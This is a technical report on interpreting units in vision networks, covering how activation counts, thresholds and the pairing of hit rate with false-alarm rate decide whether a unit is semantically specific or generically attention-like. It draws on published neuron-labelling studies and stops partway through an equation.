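# Telling generic, attention-like units from semantically specific units in vision networks

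## What a unit is and how its responses are counted

An image-recognition network turns the pixels of a picture into a label such as "dog" or "truck" by passing them through layers that each compute thousands of intermediate numbers, called units. To learn how a network reaches its answers, researchers often study these units one at a time. They show the network many pictures, note which ones make a given unit high, and label it with a word for what those pictures show. A unit that is high on nearly all pictures of dogs may detect dogs, or it may respond to anything that stands out from its background, as dogs in photographs usually do.

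If a unit is wrongly labelled "dog", someone relying on that label will take its activity on a picture of a bus as a sign that the network has detected a dog. Switching the unit off to remove the network's ability to recognize dogs may also impair its handling of buses and birds.

Telling the two cases apart is largely a matter of counting, and the counts depend on some choices that are easy to overlook.

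### What counts as a unit

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) defines a unit broadly as any scalar function of the network's input, meaning any function that returns a single number. This definition excludes larger parts with many outputs, such as whole attention heads.

In a convolutional network, the usual unit is a channel. A convolutional layer slides small filters of learned weights across its input and records how strongly each filter responds at each position. Each filter produces one map of responses, called a channel.

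A vision transformer cuts the picture into square patches and carries a list of numbers for each patch from layer to layer. In ViT-B/16, a common version with 12 blocks of layers, a picture of 224 by 224 pixels becomes 14 × 14 = 196 patches with 768 numbers each. The network classifies the picture from one extra list, the CLS token. *What Do Vision Transformers Learn?* (Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues, 2022) defines a unit as the same entry from every patch's list. For example, entry 300 across all 196 patches forms a map, much as a channel does in a convolutional network.

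Whether an entry has a recognisable meaning can depend on which list it comes from. Each block contains a feed-forward layer, which processes every patch separately and temporarily widens its list to 3,072 entries. When Ghiasi and colleagues synthesised images to maximise single entries, the images for these 3,072 entries showed recognisable subjects, while those for entries from the narrower lists inside the attention layers showed mostly high-frequency patterns. They guess that the network packs too many concepts into 768 numbers for any one number to have a clear meaning.

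Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to undo that packing. Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation*, trained one on CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions. Their autoencoder takes the 768 numbers $z$ for one patch, multiplies them by a matrix to get 49,152 numbers, sets the negative ones to zero, and uses a second matrix to turn the result $h$ back into 768 numbers. Training minimises

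$$\|\mathrm{SAE}(z)-z\|_2^2+\lambda\|h\|_1 .$$

The first term penalises errors in reconstructing $z$. The second penalises the total activation in $h$, so most of its 49,152 entries are zero on any given patch. Each entry of $h$ is a sparse feature, which also has a value at every patch, and these values form a map over the image. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) reports that most such features are rarely active in DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels.

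### From a map to one number

All these units produce a map for each picture, but counting pictures requires one number per picture. Pooling reduces the map to that number, usually by taking its maximum, its mean (or sum), or the number of patches above some threshold.

These measures can disagree about the same unit. Suppose that in one invented picture a small dog covers 6 of the 196 patches, and the unit has the value 5 on those patches and 0 elsewhere. In a second invented picture, the unit has the value 0.2 on every patch. The dog picture has the higher maximum (5 against 0.2) but the lower mean (0.15 against 0.2). It also has fewer patches above zero (6 against 196) but more above 0.5 (6 against none).

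Lim and colleagues use several valid rules within one paper, but the rules measure different things. To pick the examples that illustrate a feature, they rank pictures by its mean activation over patches. For the feature's overall frequency, they count every picture with a positive activation. To describe what is active in a particular picture, they count the patches where activation exceeds a small threshold τ, then sum those counts over all pictures of a class. A dog that fills the frame therefore adds more to the class total than a dog in the distance, so the total is not the share of dog pictures on which the feature is active.

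*Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) shows how much the counting method matters. In its evaluation tables, one autoencoder on an early layer has about 57 active features on average, 2,863 per image, and 3.4 on the CLS token. This version of CLIP has 49 patches and a CLS token, and 50 × 57 is about 2,850, so the per-image figure looks like a sum over tokens in which the same feature can count many times.

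Pooling also discards location, which matters when testing whether a unit follows objects around the image. The last layer of a vision transformer may contain little location information even before pooling. Ghiasi and colleagues found that activation maps there are nearly uniform. When they applied the classifier, which was built for the CLS token, to single patches, it still averaged 75.75% accuracy, compared with 84.20% in normal use. A flat map from the last layer is therefore poor evidence that a unit ignores where the object is.

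### Where "active" begins

Whether a unit counts as active depends on a threshold. For sparse features, the natural threshold is zero, because training pushes most values to exactly zero. Ordinary transformer neurons have no clear gap between active and inactive, because their values pass through a smooth function that leaves small nonzero values nearly everywhere.

A common way around this is to set the threshold by rank. Oikarinen and colleagues describe this rule as top-α. With α = 0.05, a unit is active on the 5% of pictures in the probe set where its value is highest. The probe set is the collection of pictures used to record the unit's responses.

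Under the rank rule, every unit is active on 5% of the probe set by construction, so its overall frequency is not a finding. If dogs make up 10% of the probe set, even a perfect dog detector can be active on at most half of the dog images, so a count is hard to interpret without its threshold. Oikarinen and colleagues remark that it is hard to find one α that works well for all neurons. In their comparison, metrics that kept the raw activations did somewhat better than those that divided them into active and inactive.

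### The rates

Once the pooling method and threshold are chosen, each picture falls into one of four cells. The counts here are made-up examples for a probe set of 1,000 pictures.

| | Unit active | Unit inactive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog pictures | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Other pictures | 630 | 270 | 900 |

From these cells come five rates:

- Activation frequency is the share of all pictures on which the unit is active: (95 + 630) / 1,000 = 72.5%.
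- The hit rate, also called recall, is the share of dog pictures on which it is active: 95 / 100 = 95%.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of other pictures on which it is active: 630 / 900 = 70%.
- Precision is the share of dogs among the pictures that activate it: 95 / 725 = 13%.
- Informedness is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate: 0.95 − 0.70 = 0.25.

"Active on 95% of dog pictures" is a frequency within a class, and the unit's frequency over the whole probe set could be almost anything. Another unit with the same 95 hits but only 18 false alarms would have an activation frequency of 11.3%, a precision of 84% and an informedness of 0.93.

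Activation frequency and precision also depend on the mix of pictures. If the unit from the table were tested on 500 pictures of dogs and 500 other pictures, with the same hit and false-alarm rates, its activation frequency would rise to 82.5% and its precision to 58%. A frequency cut-off therefore has to be interpreted relative to the image set. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, call a sparse feature dense if it is active on more than 0.1% of images. The validation set of ImageNet, the standard benchmark, has 50 pictures in each of 1,000 classes, so one class makes up 0.1% of it. Dog breeds are separate classes, so a flawless detector for dogs of all breeds would count as dense.

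Informedness is steadier, but when the category is rare it can barely fall even if the label is badly incomplete. Suppose a unit is active on exactly the 20 dogs among 1,000 pictures, but its label covers only 10 of them. The hit rate is still 100% and the false-alarm rate is 10 / 990, or 1%, so informedness falls only from 1 to 0.99. Precision drops from 100% to 50%, so the two measures are best read together. Oikarinen and colleagues found the same problem with inverse balanced accuracy, their name for informedness rescaled to run from 0 to 1. When they randomly deleted half of the correct labels, which should lower the score, it fell for only 64% of the units.

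Oikarinen and colleagues use "recall" for precision as defined above, and "precision" for the hit rate. The terms are swapped because they treat the unit's activity as the fact to predict and the concept as the prediction. In their example, a unit is active on the first three of six pictures (dog, cat, dog, bear, monkey, flamingo). By the definitions above, the unit has a hit rate of 100% and a precision of 67% for the label "dog", and a hit rate of 50% and a precision of 100% for "animal". The false-alarm rate for "animal" is undefined because every picture shows an animal.

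### Self-attention and attention-like behaviour

The word "attention" causes confusion in this area, because transformers contain a component of that name. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer, defines attention as a weighted sum. In a vision transformer it works as follows. Each patch yields three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The network multiplies a patch's query with the keys of all patches, scales the results, and turns them into weights that add up to one. The patch then receives the sum of all the values under those weights:

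$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V ,$$

where $d_k$ is the length of a key. This is self-attention, a computation that mixes information between patches. According to *Affinity-based Attention in Self-supervised Transformers Predicts Dynamics of Object Grouping in Humans* (2023), the name comes from the selective nature of the mixing.

The self-attention formula has no term that favours conspicuous things. *Self-attention in vision transformers performs perceptual grouping, not attention* (2023) argues that the dot product measures similarity and so draws similar patches together. In its experiments on five families of vision transformer, attention modules grouped shapes by features such as colour. On displays with one odd item among many alike, they generally gave more weight to the other items or to the background than to the odd one,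 the reverse of what people do. This is evidence against equating self-attention with human visual attention, at least on artificial displays, but the experiments measured whole modules and don't show what a single unit elsewhere in the network does. The grouping account is also probably too simple for the whole network. In *Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers* (2024), Pan, Philip and colleagues found that in many models the early layers are the ones that attend more to similar patches, and they point out that dissimilar patches can supply useful context.

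Attention-like behaviour is a pattern in a unit's responses in which the unit responds strongly wherever there is a conspicuous object, whatever the object is. A channel in a convolutional network with no self-attention can behave this way. Showing that a unit does so requires recording its responses across many categories. Inspecting attention weights is not a substitute, and neither is a map that lights up on one region. For example, Ghiasi and colleagues show a unit whose map resembles a saliency map, which highlights what matters to a classifier. In a photograph of a lizard on a gravel road, the bright region is the gravel. The unit responds to the texture and is inactive on the lizard, the most conspicuous thing in the picture.

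### Breadth in early layers

Being active across many categories does not make a unit attention-like either. Units in early layers can be expected to show this breadth because they respond mostly to edges, colours and textures, which appear in pictures of nearly everything. A unit for green will be active on frogs, lawns and some trucks, so its false-alarm rate for "frog" is high even though it is quite selective for the colour.

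The most detailed layer-by-layer figures come from *From Colors to Classes* (Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues, 2025). It examines four vision transformers that share an architecture (12 blocks, 768 neurons labelled in each) but were trained differently. One was trained on labelled images, and the others are DINOv2, CLIP, and MAE, which learns by filling in hidden parts of pictures. The comparison model was ResNet50, a convolutional network. The probe set held 113,305 images.

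Dorszewski and colleagues labeled the neurons with CLIP-Dissect, an automatic method. It uses CLIP to score how well each of 20,000 common English words fits each probe image, and it records every neuron's activation on every image. It then gives each neuron the word that best fits its most activating images, after lowering the scores of words that fit everything. The researchers kept only neurons whose match score exceeded the average for their layer, which left about 310 to 330 of the 768 neurons in each layer.

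In the early layers, those neurons shared fewer than 100 different words. The number roughly doubled by the late layers, though in DINOv2 it dipped slightly before jumping in the last layer. The early count was low because many neurons had the same word. In the first layer of the label-trained model, 19 neurons had the word "green", whereas a late-layer word usually appeared once or twice. Colours were the largest category in the first layer of every transformer and had almost vanished by the last. Textures and materials were prominent in the early and middle layers (almost half of the labelled neurons in MAE's middle layers), and objects, animals and plants dominated the late layers. ResNet50 followed the same general course. A transformer can combine information from the whole picture in its first layer, while an early convolutional filter covers only a small part of it, yet the transformers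 still started with colours.

The trend looks solid because it holds across five models and two architectures, but the individual labels are less trustworthy. More than half of the neurons in each transformer layer fell below the cut-off, and because the cut-off is the layer's own average, the study cannot show whether some layers have more interpretable neurons than others. The labels are also based only on the most activating images. Gu and colleagues tested how informative such images are by asking a language model which of two new pictures would activate a sparse feature more. On a set of bird photographs, with features from the vision transformer DINOv3, the language model was right 66.3% of the time when it saw only highly activating examples, and 73.0% when it also saw examples with low activation. A neuron in a late layer that CLIP-Dissect labels "elephant" may well respond, less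 strongly, to every large animal in the probe set, and the label comes with no false-alarm rate that would reveal this.

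## Why frequent activation does not establish meaning

The step from "this unit is active on nearly every dog picture" to "this unit detects dogs" is easy to take without noticing. Written out, the argument has a single premise:

1. The unit is active on most pictures of class C.
2. Therefore the unit represents C, and its activity on a new picture is a sign of C.

A unit's hit rate for a class is the share of that class's images on which the unit is active. A high hit rate does not establish that the unit detects the class, because a unit that is active on every image has a perfect hit rate for every class, and by the same reasoning would count as a detector of dogs, buses and mushrooms.

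The argument requires a second premise, that the unit is seldom active on pictures outside C (a low false-alarm rate). Testing the unit on more dog pictures cannot establish this, because false alarms occur only on pictures without dogs.

### How much an active unit tells

The likelihood ratio puts the two rates together. Write $h$ for the hit rate and $f$ for the false-alarm rate. Then

$$\mathrm{LR}=\frac{h}{f}$$

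is how many times more often the unit is active on a picture of C than on another picture. Bayes' rule turns this into a probability. The odds that a picture shows C, once the unit is known to be active, are the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio. If a share $p$ of all pictures show C, this is the same as

$$\text{precision}=\frac{hp}{hp+f(1-p)} .$$

The made-up dog unit from the table of rates has a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 70%, so its likelihood ratio is 1.36. Dogs made up 100 of the 1,000 pictures, so learning that the unit is active changes the odds of a dog from 1 to 9 to 1.36 to 9, which raises the probability from 10% to 13%. The rival unit with 18 false alarms has the same hit rate but a likelihood ratio of 47.5, so its activation raises the probability from 10% to 84%.

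The hit rate cannot exceed 1, so the ratio of the hit rate to the false-alarm rate $f$ cannot exceed $1/f$. If the false-alarm rate is 70%, the maximum is 1.43, and raising the hit rate from 95% to 100% would increase the ratio only from 1.36 to 1.43. Halving the false-alarm rate without changing the hit rate would double the ratio.

A high hit rate is informative mainly when the unit is inactive. The ratio is then $(1-h)/(1-f)$, which for the dog unit is 0.05 / 0.30, or one sixth. The unit's inactivity is therefore fairly good evidence against a dog, even though its activity is poor evidence for one.

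### Sixty-four neurons in a scene classifier

*Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler, 2024) gives both rates for a set of labelled neurons, so this arithmetic can be done on a real network. ResNet50V2 is a convolutional network, trained here to sort photographs from ADE20K, a collection of annotated scenes, into ten kinds, such as bathroom, highway and skyscraper. Its last hidden layer has 64 neurons.

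The labelling method came from Dalal, Sarker and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning*. They ran 1,370 ADE20K pictures through the network. For each neuron, they put the pictures that produced at least 80% of its maximum activation in one group and those that produced at most 20% in another. In a step called concept induction, a logic program then searched about 2 million categories drawn from Wikipedia for one that fitted the objects annotated in the first group but not those in the second. For neuron 1 it returned "cross_walk".

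To test a label, the researchers searched for it on Google Images, downloaded the results, and counted how many activated the neuron. They considered the label confirmed if at least 80% did, "regardless of how much or how often it activates for non-target images". This rule treats frequent activation for target images as enough to establish meaning. The researchers also published the activation rates for non-target images alongside those for target images, and the high non-target rates led to the error-margin paper.

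Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, used the same rule to compare three sources of labels. Concept induction produced 19 distinct confirmed labels, the language model GPT-4 produced 14, and CLIP-Dissect produced 5. Because the rule ignores false alarms, these totals do not show which method found the most selective labels.

The rates below count any activation above zero. The first two columns of figures come from the error-margin study, and the rest are calculated from them using the formulas above.

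| Neuron | Label | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Likelihood ratio | Precision if half of pictures show it | Precision if 1 in 100 does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | central reservation | 95.5% | 85.0% | 1.12 | 53% | 1.1% |
| 0 | building | 89.0% | 72.3% | 1.23 | 55% | 1.2% |
| 22 | skyscraper | 99.4% | 54.9% | 1.81 | 64% | 1.8% |
| 62 | buffet | 83.6% | 32.7% | 2.56 | 72% | 2.5% |
| 41 | open fireplace and coffee table | 88.5% | 16.4% | 5.40 | 84% | 5.2% |

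All five neurons meet the 80% threshold. Neuron 43 has a higher hit rate than neuron 41 but is much weaker evidence for its label, "central reservation" (the strip between the two sides of a divided road). It is also active on 85% of the pictures that Google returned for the other labels, which include "pillow" and "lid, soap dispenser". Neuron 41 has the highest ratio of hit rate to false-alarm rate of any single neuron in the study's list, but if one picture in a hundred showed a fireplace with a coffee table, about 19 in 20 of its activations would still be false alarms.

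Neuron 22 is unusual because it is much more informative when inactive. It is inactive on 0.6% of skyscraper pictures and 45.1% of other pictures, so inactivity cuts the odds that a picture shows a skyscraper about seventyfold.

A significance test does not establish that neuron 43 is specific to its label. In the 2023 study, Dalal and colleagues used held-out pictures to test whether each neuron's activations were higher on pictures for its own label than on the rest. Of 20 confirmed labels, 19 passed, and only neuron 0 ("building") failed. Neuron 43 passed with a p-value below 0.00001, averaging 7.43 on its own pictures and 3.71 on the others. But the test only detects a difference in activation strength, and a neuron that is active on almost every picture can still be reliably more active on some of them.

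(The 2023 paper describes its percentages as counting only activations above 80% of the maximum. Its own averages rule this out. For neuron 1 the 80% mark is 8.72, and if 91% of the held-back crosswalk pictures had reached it, their average would be at least 7.9, whereas the paper gives 4.17. The error-margin study lists matching percentages under a threshold of zero, which fits.)

### Raising the threshold

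If neuron 43 responds more strongly to its own pictures, counting only strong activations should lower its false-alarm rate. In the error-margin study, Dalal and colleagues repeated the false-alarm counts with thresholds at 20%, 40% and 60% of each neuron's maximum activation. Neuron 43's rate fell from 85.0% to 58.0% at the first threshold, 19.7% at the second and 2.9% at the third. The buffet neuron's rate fell from 32.7% to 12.4%, 3.7% and 0.8% at the same thresholds.

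The study reports hit rates only for the zero threshold, so its tables do not show how many target pictures each neuron would miss at the higher thresholds. A stricter threshold can lower the hit rate but cannot raise it, and the likelihood ratio improves only if the hit rate falls by a smaller factor than the false-alarm rate.

In the 2023 results, neuron 1's maximum activation was 10.90, so a 40% threshold would be 4.36. Its median activation on the 47 held-back crosswalk pictures was 4.13. If the later study used the same maximum, a 40% threshold would miss more than half of the crosswalks. That threshold might still be better for someone who wants to trust each detection rather than find every crosswalk, because it lowers the false-alarm rate from 28.2% to 1.5%. Even a hit rate of 30% would then be about 20 times the false-alarm rate, compared with 3.1 times at the zero threshold.

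The false-alarm rate also depends on which pictures without the concept are used. As a check, Dalal and colleagues took 1,050 ADE20K pictures and paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to add missing annotations. Neuron 43 was active on 44.9% of the pictures without a central reservation, down from 85.0%. The buffet neuron's false-alarm rate rose from 32.7% to 40.1%, and at the 20% threshold it doubled from 12.4% to 25.8%.

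The researchers conclude that the Google false-alarm rates stay about the same or improve on ADE20K. This is mostly right at the zero threshold, where the rates are lower for 28 of the 33 labels. At the 40% threshold, only 18 are lower, and "cross_walk" is listed as confirmed there even though its rate rose from 1.5% to 9.8%. A false-alarm rate measured on one collection of pictures is therefore an unreliable guide to the rate on another, particularly at the strict thresholds where the rates look best.

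### When an error margin is not a chance of error

Dalal and colleagues call the share of non-target pictures that activate a neuron the label's "error margin". For buffets at the 20% threshold, the margin is 12.374%. They wrongly interpret this to mean that if the neuron reaches the threshold on a new picture, the network has detected a buffet, with at most about a 12.374% chance of being wrong.

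That figure is the chance that the unit activates when there is no buffet. The chance that a detection is wrong when the unit activates also depends on how common buffets are.

Both rates are available at the zero threshold, and they show how large the gap can be. In a set of 10,000 pictures of which 100 show a buffet, the neuron would be active on about 84 of those 100 and about 3,239 of the other 9,900. Only 2.5% of the 3,323 pictures that activate it would show a buffet, so its precision as a buffet detector would be 2.5%. If 5,000 of the 10,000 pictures showed buffets, the same neuron with the same two rates would be active on 4,180 pictures with buffets and 1,636 without, and its precision would be 72%.

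The 20% threshold, to which the claim refers, needs a bound because its hit rate is unknown. The hit rate there cannot be higher than the 83.6% at zero. Granting the full 83.6%, precision is at most 6.4% when one picture in a hundred shows a buffet, so at least 93% of detections are wrong. More generally, the share of wrong detections stays at or below $f$ only if

$$p\ \ge\ \frac{1-f}{1-f+h}.$$

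With $f$ = 12.4% and $h$ = 83.6%, buffets would have to appear in at least 51% of all pictures for the claim to be true.

### Which scores notice a bad label

Many of the scores used to summarize how well a label fits a unit have the same flaw as the argument from frequency. Oikarinen and colleagues devised two checks that expose this flaw. Both start with a correct label for a unit, recorded as a yes or no for every picture, and then change some of those answers to make the label wrong.

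- The Missing Labels Test changes a random half of the yeses to no. The result imitates a label that is too narrow, such as "black cat" for a unit that is active on all cats.
- The Extra Labels Test changes random noes to yes until there are twice as many yeses. The result imitates a label that is too broad, such as "animal" for a unit that is active only on dogs.

A usable score should fall both times. The researchers counted only falls larger than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, and passed a score if it fell for more than 90% of units. They tested 18 scores on real units from eight vision and language settings, and on simulated units that matched their labels perfectly. The table gives the results for the real units, with names changed to this report's terms.

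| Score | Fell when labels were missing | Fell when labels were added | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 46% of units | 99.8% | fails |
| Precision | 99% | 0% | fails |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% | fails |
| Informedness, rescaled | 64% | 99.5% | fails |
| IoU | 94% | 99.8% | passes |
| F1-score | 94% | 99.8% | passes |
| Correlation | 99% | 99.9% | passes |

The hit rate fails because deleting yes labels at random does not systematically change how often the unit is active on the pictures that keep theirs. The rate rises or falls by chance, which explains a figure near half. For the simulated perfect units, it never fell. A score based on hit rate alone does not measure activity on pictures outside the label, so neuron 43 would score highly for "central reservation".

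Precision fails in the opposite direction, because broadening a label can never lower the share of activating pictures that fit it. A common way to check labels is to show people a unit's most activating pictures and ask whether the label fits. Oikarinen and colleagues show that this test measures only precision, so it cannot detect a label that is too broad.

Recall alone is therefore not enough, whether "recall" means the hit rate, as in Dalal and colleagues, or precision, as in Oikarinen and colleagues.

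Accuracy, the share of pictures on which the unit and the label agree, does badly on both tests because most pictures neither activate the unit nor carry the label. This also casts doubt on the concept-induction labels, which are selected by a form of accuracy called coverage. Coverage is the share of strongly and weakly activating pictures that a category sorts correctly, and it leaves out pictures between 20% and 80% of the maximum activation. The label "central reservation" had a coverage of 0.986, even though the neuron's likelihood ratio was only 1.12.

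The scores that pass drop under both kinds of mistake, even when the label is rare. IoU and the F1-score do this because they ignore pictures that neither activate the unit nor carry the label. IoU (intersection over union) is the number of hits divided by the number of pictures that activate the unit, carry the label, or both. The made-up dog unit scores 95 / 730, or 13%, and the more selective unit scores 95 / 118, or 81%. For a unit that matches its label perfectly, either test halves IoU, however rare the label is. Accuracy falls by only half the unit's activation frequency in the Missing Labels Test, so it falls by 0.0005 for a unit active on one picture in a thousand.

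The spoiled labels are random, unlike real mistakes, so Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the tests on ImageNet with real narrower and broader categories. For most scores, the pattern hardly changed. They also stress that passing the tests is necessary but not sufficient. Cosine similarity passes both, but its ability to pick out the right labels fell almost to zero when the researchers added 1 to every activation of a set of units. The other scores were unaffected. Cosine similarity matches units that have a high average activation with very general labels, so it is a bad choice where some units may be active on everything.

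A good scoring method can also fail because of how the images are chosen. Correlation failed the Extra Labels Test when half of the sample came from the unit's most activating images, because the sample then contained too few images that could have counted against a broad label.

A high hit rate is evidence of selectivity under the rank rule, which counts a unit as active only on, say, its top 5% of pictures, because this limits how common false alarms can be. If a class makes up 1% of the pictures and the unit is active on 95% of that class, its false-alarm rate is at most 4.1% and its likelihood ratio is at least 23. These bounds follow from the threshold, without counting activations on other classes. Most claims that a unit is "almost always active" on a class do not use a threshold this strict.

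### Frequent units that do have a meaning

Frequently active units can still be interpretable, so it would be a mistake to discard a unit just because it is often active. Lim and colleagues, for instance, found interpretable features among the frequently active ones in their autoencoder for CLIP.

A unit is interpretable if *some* description fits its activity, even if that description differs from the class in which somebody first noticed the unit. Frequency limits which descriptions can fit. If a unit is active on a share $F$ of the pictures and a class makes up a share $p$, the precision of the class label cannot exceed $p/F$, even if the unit is active on every picture of the class. The dog unit was active on 72.5% of pictures, and 10% of all pictures showed dogs, so "dog" could not have a precision above 14%. A label with a precision near 100% would have to describe something present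 in at least about 72.5% of the pictures.

A unit that activates often may well have a clear meaning, provided that the meaning is common in the probe set, like "outdoors" in a collection of landscapes. Its frequency does rule out a narrow label with high precision.

### Codes spread over several neurons

Dalal and colleagues themselves raise a different objection, that a network may spread information over many neurons, each of which responds to various things, and represent something specific only when several are active together. They therefore find the false alarms unsurprising. On this view, a high false-alarm rate in one neuron is not a defect.

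The study's own data support the idea up to a point. Several neurons had labels related to skyscrapers, and the study counted how often they were active together. Neurons 22 and 54 are both active on 97.2% of skyscraper pictures and 47.4% of others, a likelihood ratio of 2.05. Requiring neuron 63 as well gives 95.4% and 29.1%, a ratio of 3.28. Adding neuron 26 gives 80.6% and 13.1%, a ratio of 6.16. This ratio is higher than for any single neuron in the study, but the combination misses about one skyscraper picture in five. It is also still weak evidence when skyscrapers are rare. If one picture in a hundred shows a skyscraper, the chance of a skyscraper when all four neurons are active is about 6%.

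The gain is also smaller than it would be if the neurons made their mistakes independently. Their separate ratios would then multiply to give 4.6 for neurons 22, 54 and 63 together, but the measured ratio is 3.28. This suggests that the same pictures set off false alarms in several of the neurons. The comparison is rough because the study seems to have used different pictures for single neurons and for groups. Neuron 63 has a hit rate of 94.4% alone and 95.4% when combined with the other two, which would be impossible if both rates came from the same pictures.

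Combining neurons with a stricter threshold may greatly reduce false alarms. When all four neurons had to exceed 40% of their maximum activation, the false-alarm rate was 0.015% on the Google pictures and 0.23% on ADE20K. The hit rate is missing, and it matters even more here because a picture has to pass four strict thresholds at once.

If the code is spread across several neurons, the label belongs to the combination, which needs its own hit rate and false-alarm rate, like a single neuron. Finding the right combination is hard because 64 neurons allow about $2^{64}$ groups. Dalal and colleagues tested only groups whose members already had related labels, so they would have missed a group that indicates skyscrapers through neurons with unrelated labels. A spread-out code also does not justify calling neuron 43 a detector of central reservations, because that label is wrong if the information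 exists only in the joint activity of several neurons.

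## What makes a unit generic or attention-like

A high false-alarm rate shows that "dog" is the wrong label for a unit, but not what the unit responds to instead. A unit is generic if its response hardly depends on the category of the pictured object. Such a unit may respond to objects of every kind, or to something that photographs of every kind have in common, such as a patch of plain background.

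### Three conditions

Researchers have no agreed name or test for a unit that responds to whatever stands out. As a working definition, a unit is attention-like if it meets three conditions:

1. It responds to conspicuous objects of almost any category.
2. When the object moves within the picture, the peak of the unit's activation map moves with it.
3. When the object disappears and background fills its place, the unit's response falls.

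Ordinary labelled photographs are enough to check condition 1. A unit that is active on about 95% of pictures of dogs, buses, birds and chairs alike has a likelihood ratio near 1 for each class. Checking conditions 2 and 3 requires pairs of pictures that differ only in where the object is, or in whether there is one. Some researchers call a sparse feature "universal" when it is active on images from nearly every class, but this is evidence only for condition 1.

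"Conspicuous" can describe something that looks different from its surroundings or something people would pick out as the subject of a picture. *Saliency Suppressed, Semantics Surfaced* (Opiełka, Loke and Scholte, 2024) uses the first meaning, through a standard model of visual saliency in which a location stands out if it differs from its surroundings in colour, orientation or intensity. By that measure, a scratch on a wall is salient, but a grey lizard on grey gravel may not be. The working definition is about objects, so it has to cover the lizard too, since people would still pick it out as the subject.

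The table lists what idealised units should do.

| Unit | 1. Any category | 2. Peak moves with the object | 3. Falls without the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention-like | yes | yes | yes |
| Dog detector | no | yes | yes |
| Always-on | yes | no | no |
| Image centre | yes | no | no |
| Plain background | yes | no | no, may rise |
| Edge or contrast | mostly | if the object has the strongest edges | if the background is plain |

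### Always-on units and white noise

An always-on unit meets condition 1 because it is active whatever the picture shows. Removing the object reveals this, since the unit stays active. An extreme version of this check is to give the network an input with no scene at all.

Lin, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic*, did this with white noise, in which every pixel has a random value. They took each patch's key from the last attention layer and looked for directions (weighted sums of the key's entries) that varied smoothly across the image. Each weighted sum gives one number per patch, so it counts as a unit in the broad sense. Neighbouring patches of noise are unrelated, so any smooth pattern must come from the network.

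The researchers found such patterns in all three model families they studied closely. The patterns were faint in DINO, a vision transformer from 2021, and strong in its successors DINOv2 and DINOv3. In the base-size DINOv2, 8% of the directions carry these patterns and account for 53% of the variance between patches on ordinary photographs. In DINOv3, 2% of the directions carry them and account for 65% of the variance.

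To measure how much of a response is the same for every input, Lin and colleagues fed each model eight noise images and computed

$$\kappa=\frac{\left\langle \tfrac14\sum_{i=1}^{4}R_i,\ \tfrac14\sum_{i=5}^{8}R_i\right\rangle}{\tfrac18\sum_{i=1}^{8}\|R_i\|^2},$$

where $R_i$ is the response to noise image $i$ after subtracting its average over patches. If the response never changes, κ is 1, and if it changes entirely with the noise, κ is 0. The same calculation would work for a single unit, with one gap. Subtracting the average erases a response that is equally high on every patch, so κ detects a fixed pattern but misses a flat constant. The unit's plain average on noise would catch that.

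A direction with a fixed pattern on noise may still carry information about a photograph, so these directions are not necessarily strictly always-on. But they show that a tidy activation map can appear even when the image contains no object.

### Units for the centre and for the background

Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, so a unit that activates strongly at the image centre will overlap with dogs, buses and birds. Vision transformers add a position code to every patch, so a neuron could respond to the centre without using the picture's content. Such a unit fails condition 2 when the object is in a corner. A unit that responds to any object, but only near the centre, is harder to spot because it meets condition 3 and fails only condition 2.

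The image centre is a strong baseline. *A Saccade-inspired Approach to Image Classification using Vision Transformer Attention Maps* (Dallain, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a ResNet-50 classified ImageNet pictures from a single square of 48 by 48 pixels, about 2% of the image. Squares chosen by GBVS, a classical saliency model based on low-level contrast, gave better accuracy than random squares but worse than always taking the middle. A unit whose map overlaps well with objects on ImageNet may therefore only be marking the centre.

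A unit that responds to plain backgrounds also meets condition 1, because photographs of nearly everything include some sky, wall or lawn. If the unit's map is pooled by its maximum, the unit looks equally active on all of them. The map also changes when the object moves, because activation is low wherever the object covers the background. A background unit would therefore pass a test that checked only whether the map changed, so condition 2 requires the peak to move with the object.

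### Edges and contrast

An edge or contrast unit is the hardest to rule out. When a bird is against a clear sky, the unit meets all three conditions because the bird supplies the only edges. But on gravel, the stones keep the unit's activation high even after the lizard is gone. If a smooth object sits on a rough surface, the activation may be lowest on the object.

This alternative seems more serious for some architectures than for others. Opiełka and colleagues used 1,150 photographs to check whether pairs with similar saliency maps also produced similar activations in a network's layers. Among networks trained to classify objects, ResNets carried more of this saliency information than vision transformers did. The researchers then pasted a second picture near the border of each photograph, covering a tenth of its area. When the added picture stood out in colour or contrast, it disturbed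 the saliency information in the classification-trained ResNets more than in the smaller vision transformers.

The contrast check is therefore more urgent for an apparently attention-like channel in a ResNet than for a neuron in a small transformer. However, the study compared whole layers, and a layer can carry information about contrast even if no single unit is devoted to it. In the earliest layers of ResNets trained with CLIP's method, the relation to the saliency maps was negative, which the researchers interpreted as suppression of saliency.

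### Averaging a whole layer

Comparing a network's activations with human gaze is another way to look for attention-like behaviour. An early example is Zanca and Gori (2018), *Visual Attention driven by Convolutional Features*. They used Inception-v3, a convolutional network that had learned to classify ImageNet pictures and had received no gaze data. Its last convolutional layer has 2,048 channels on a grid of 8 by 8 positions. Zanca and Gori averaged all the channels at each position $x$,

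$$M(x)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f_k(x),$$

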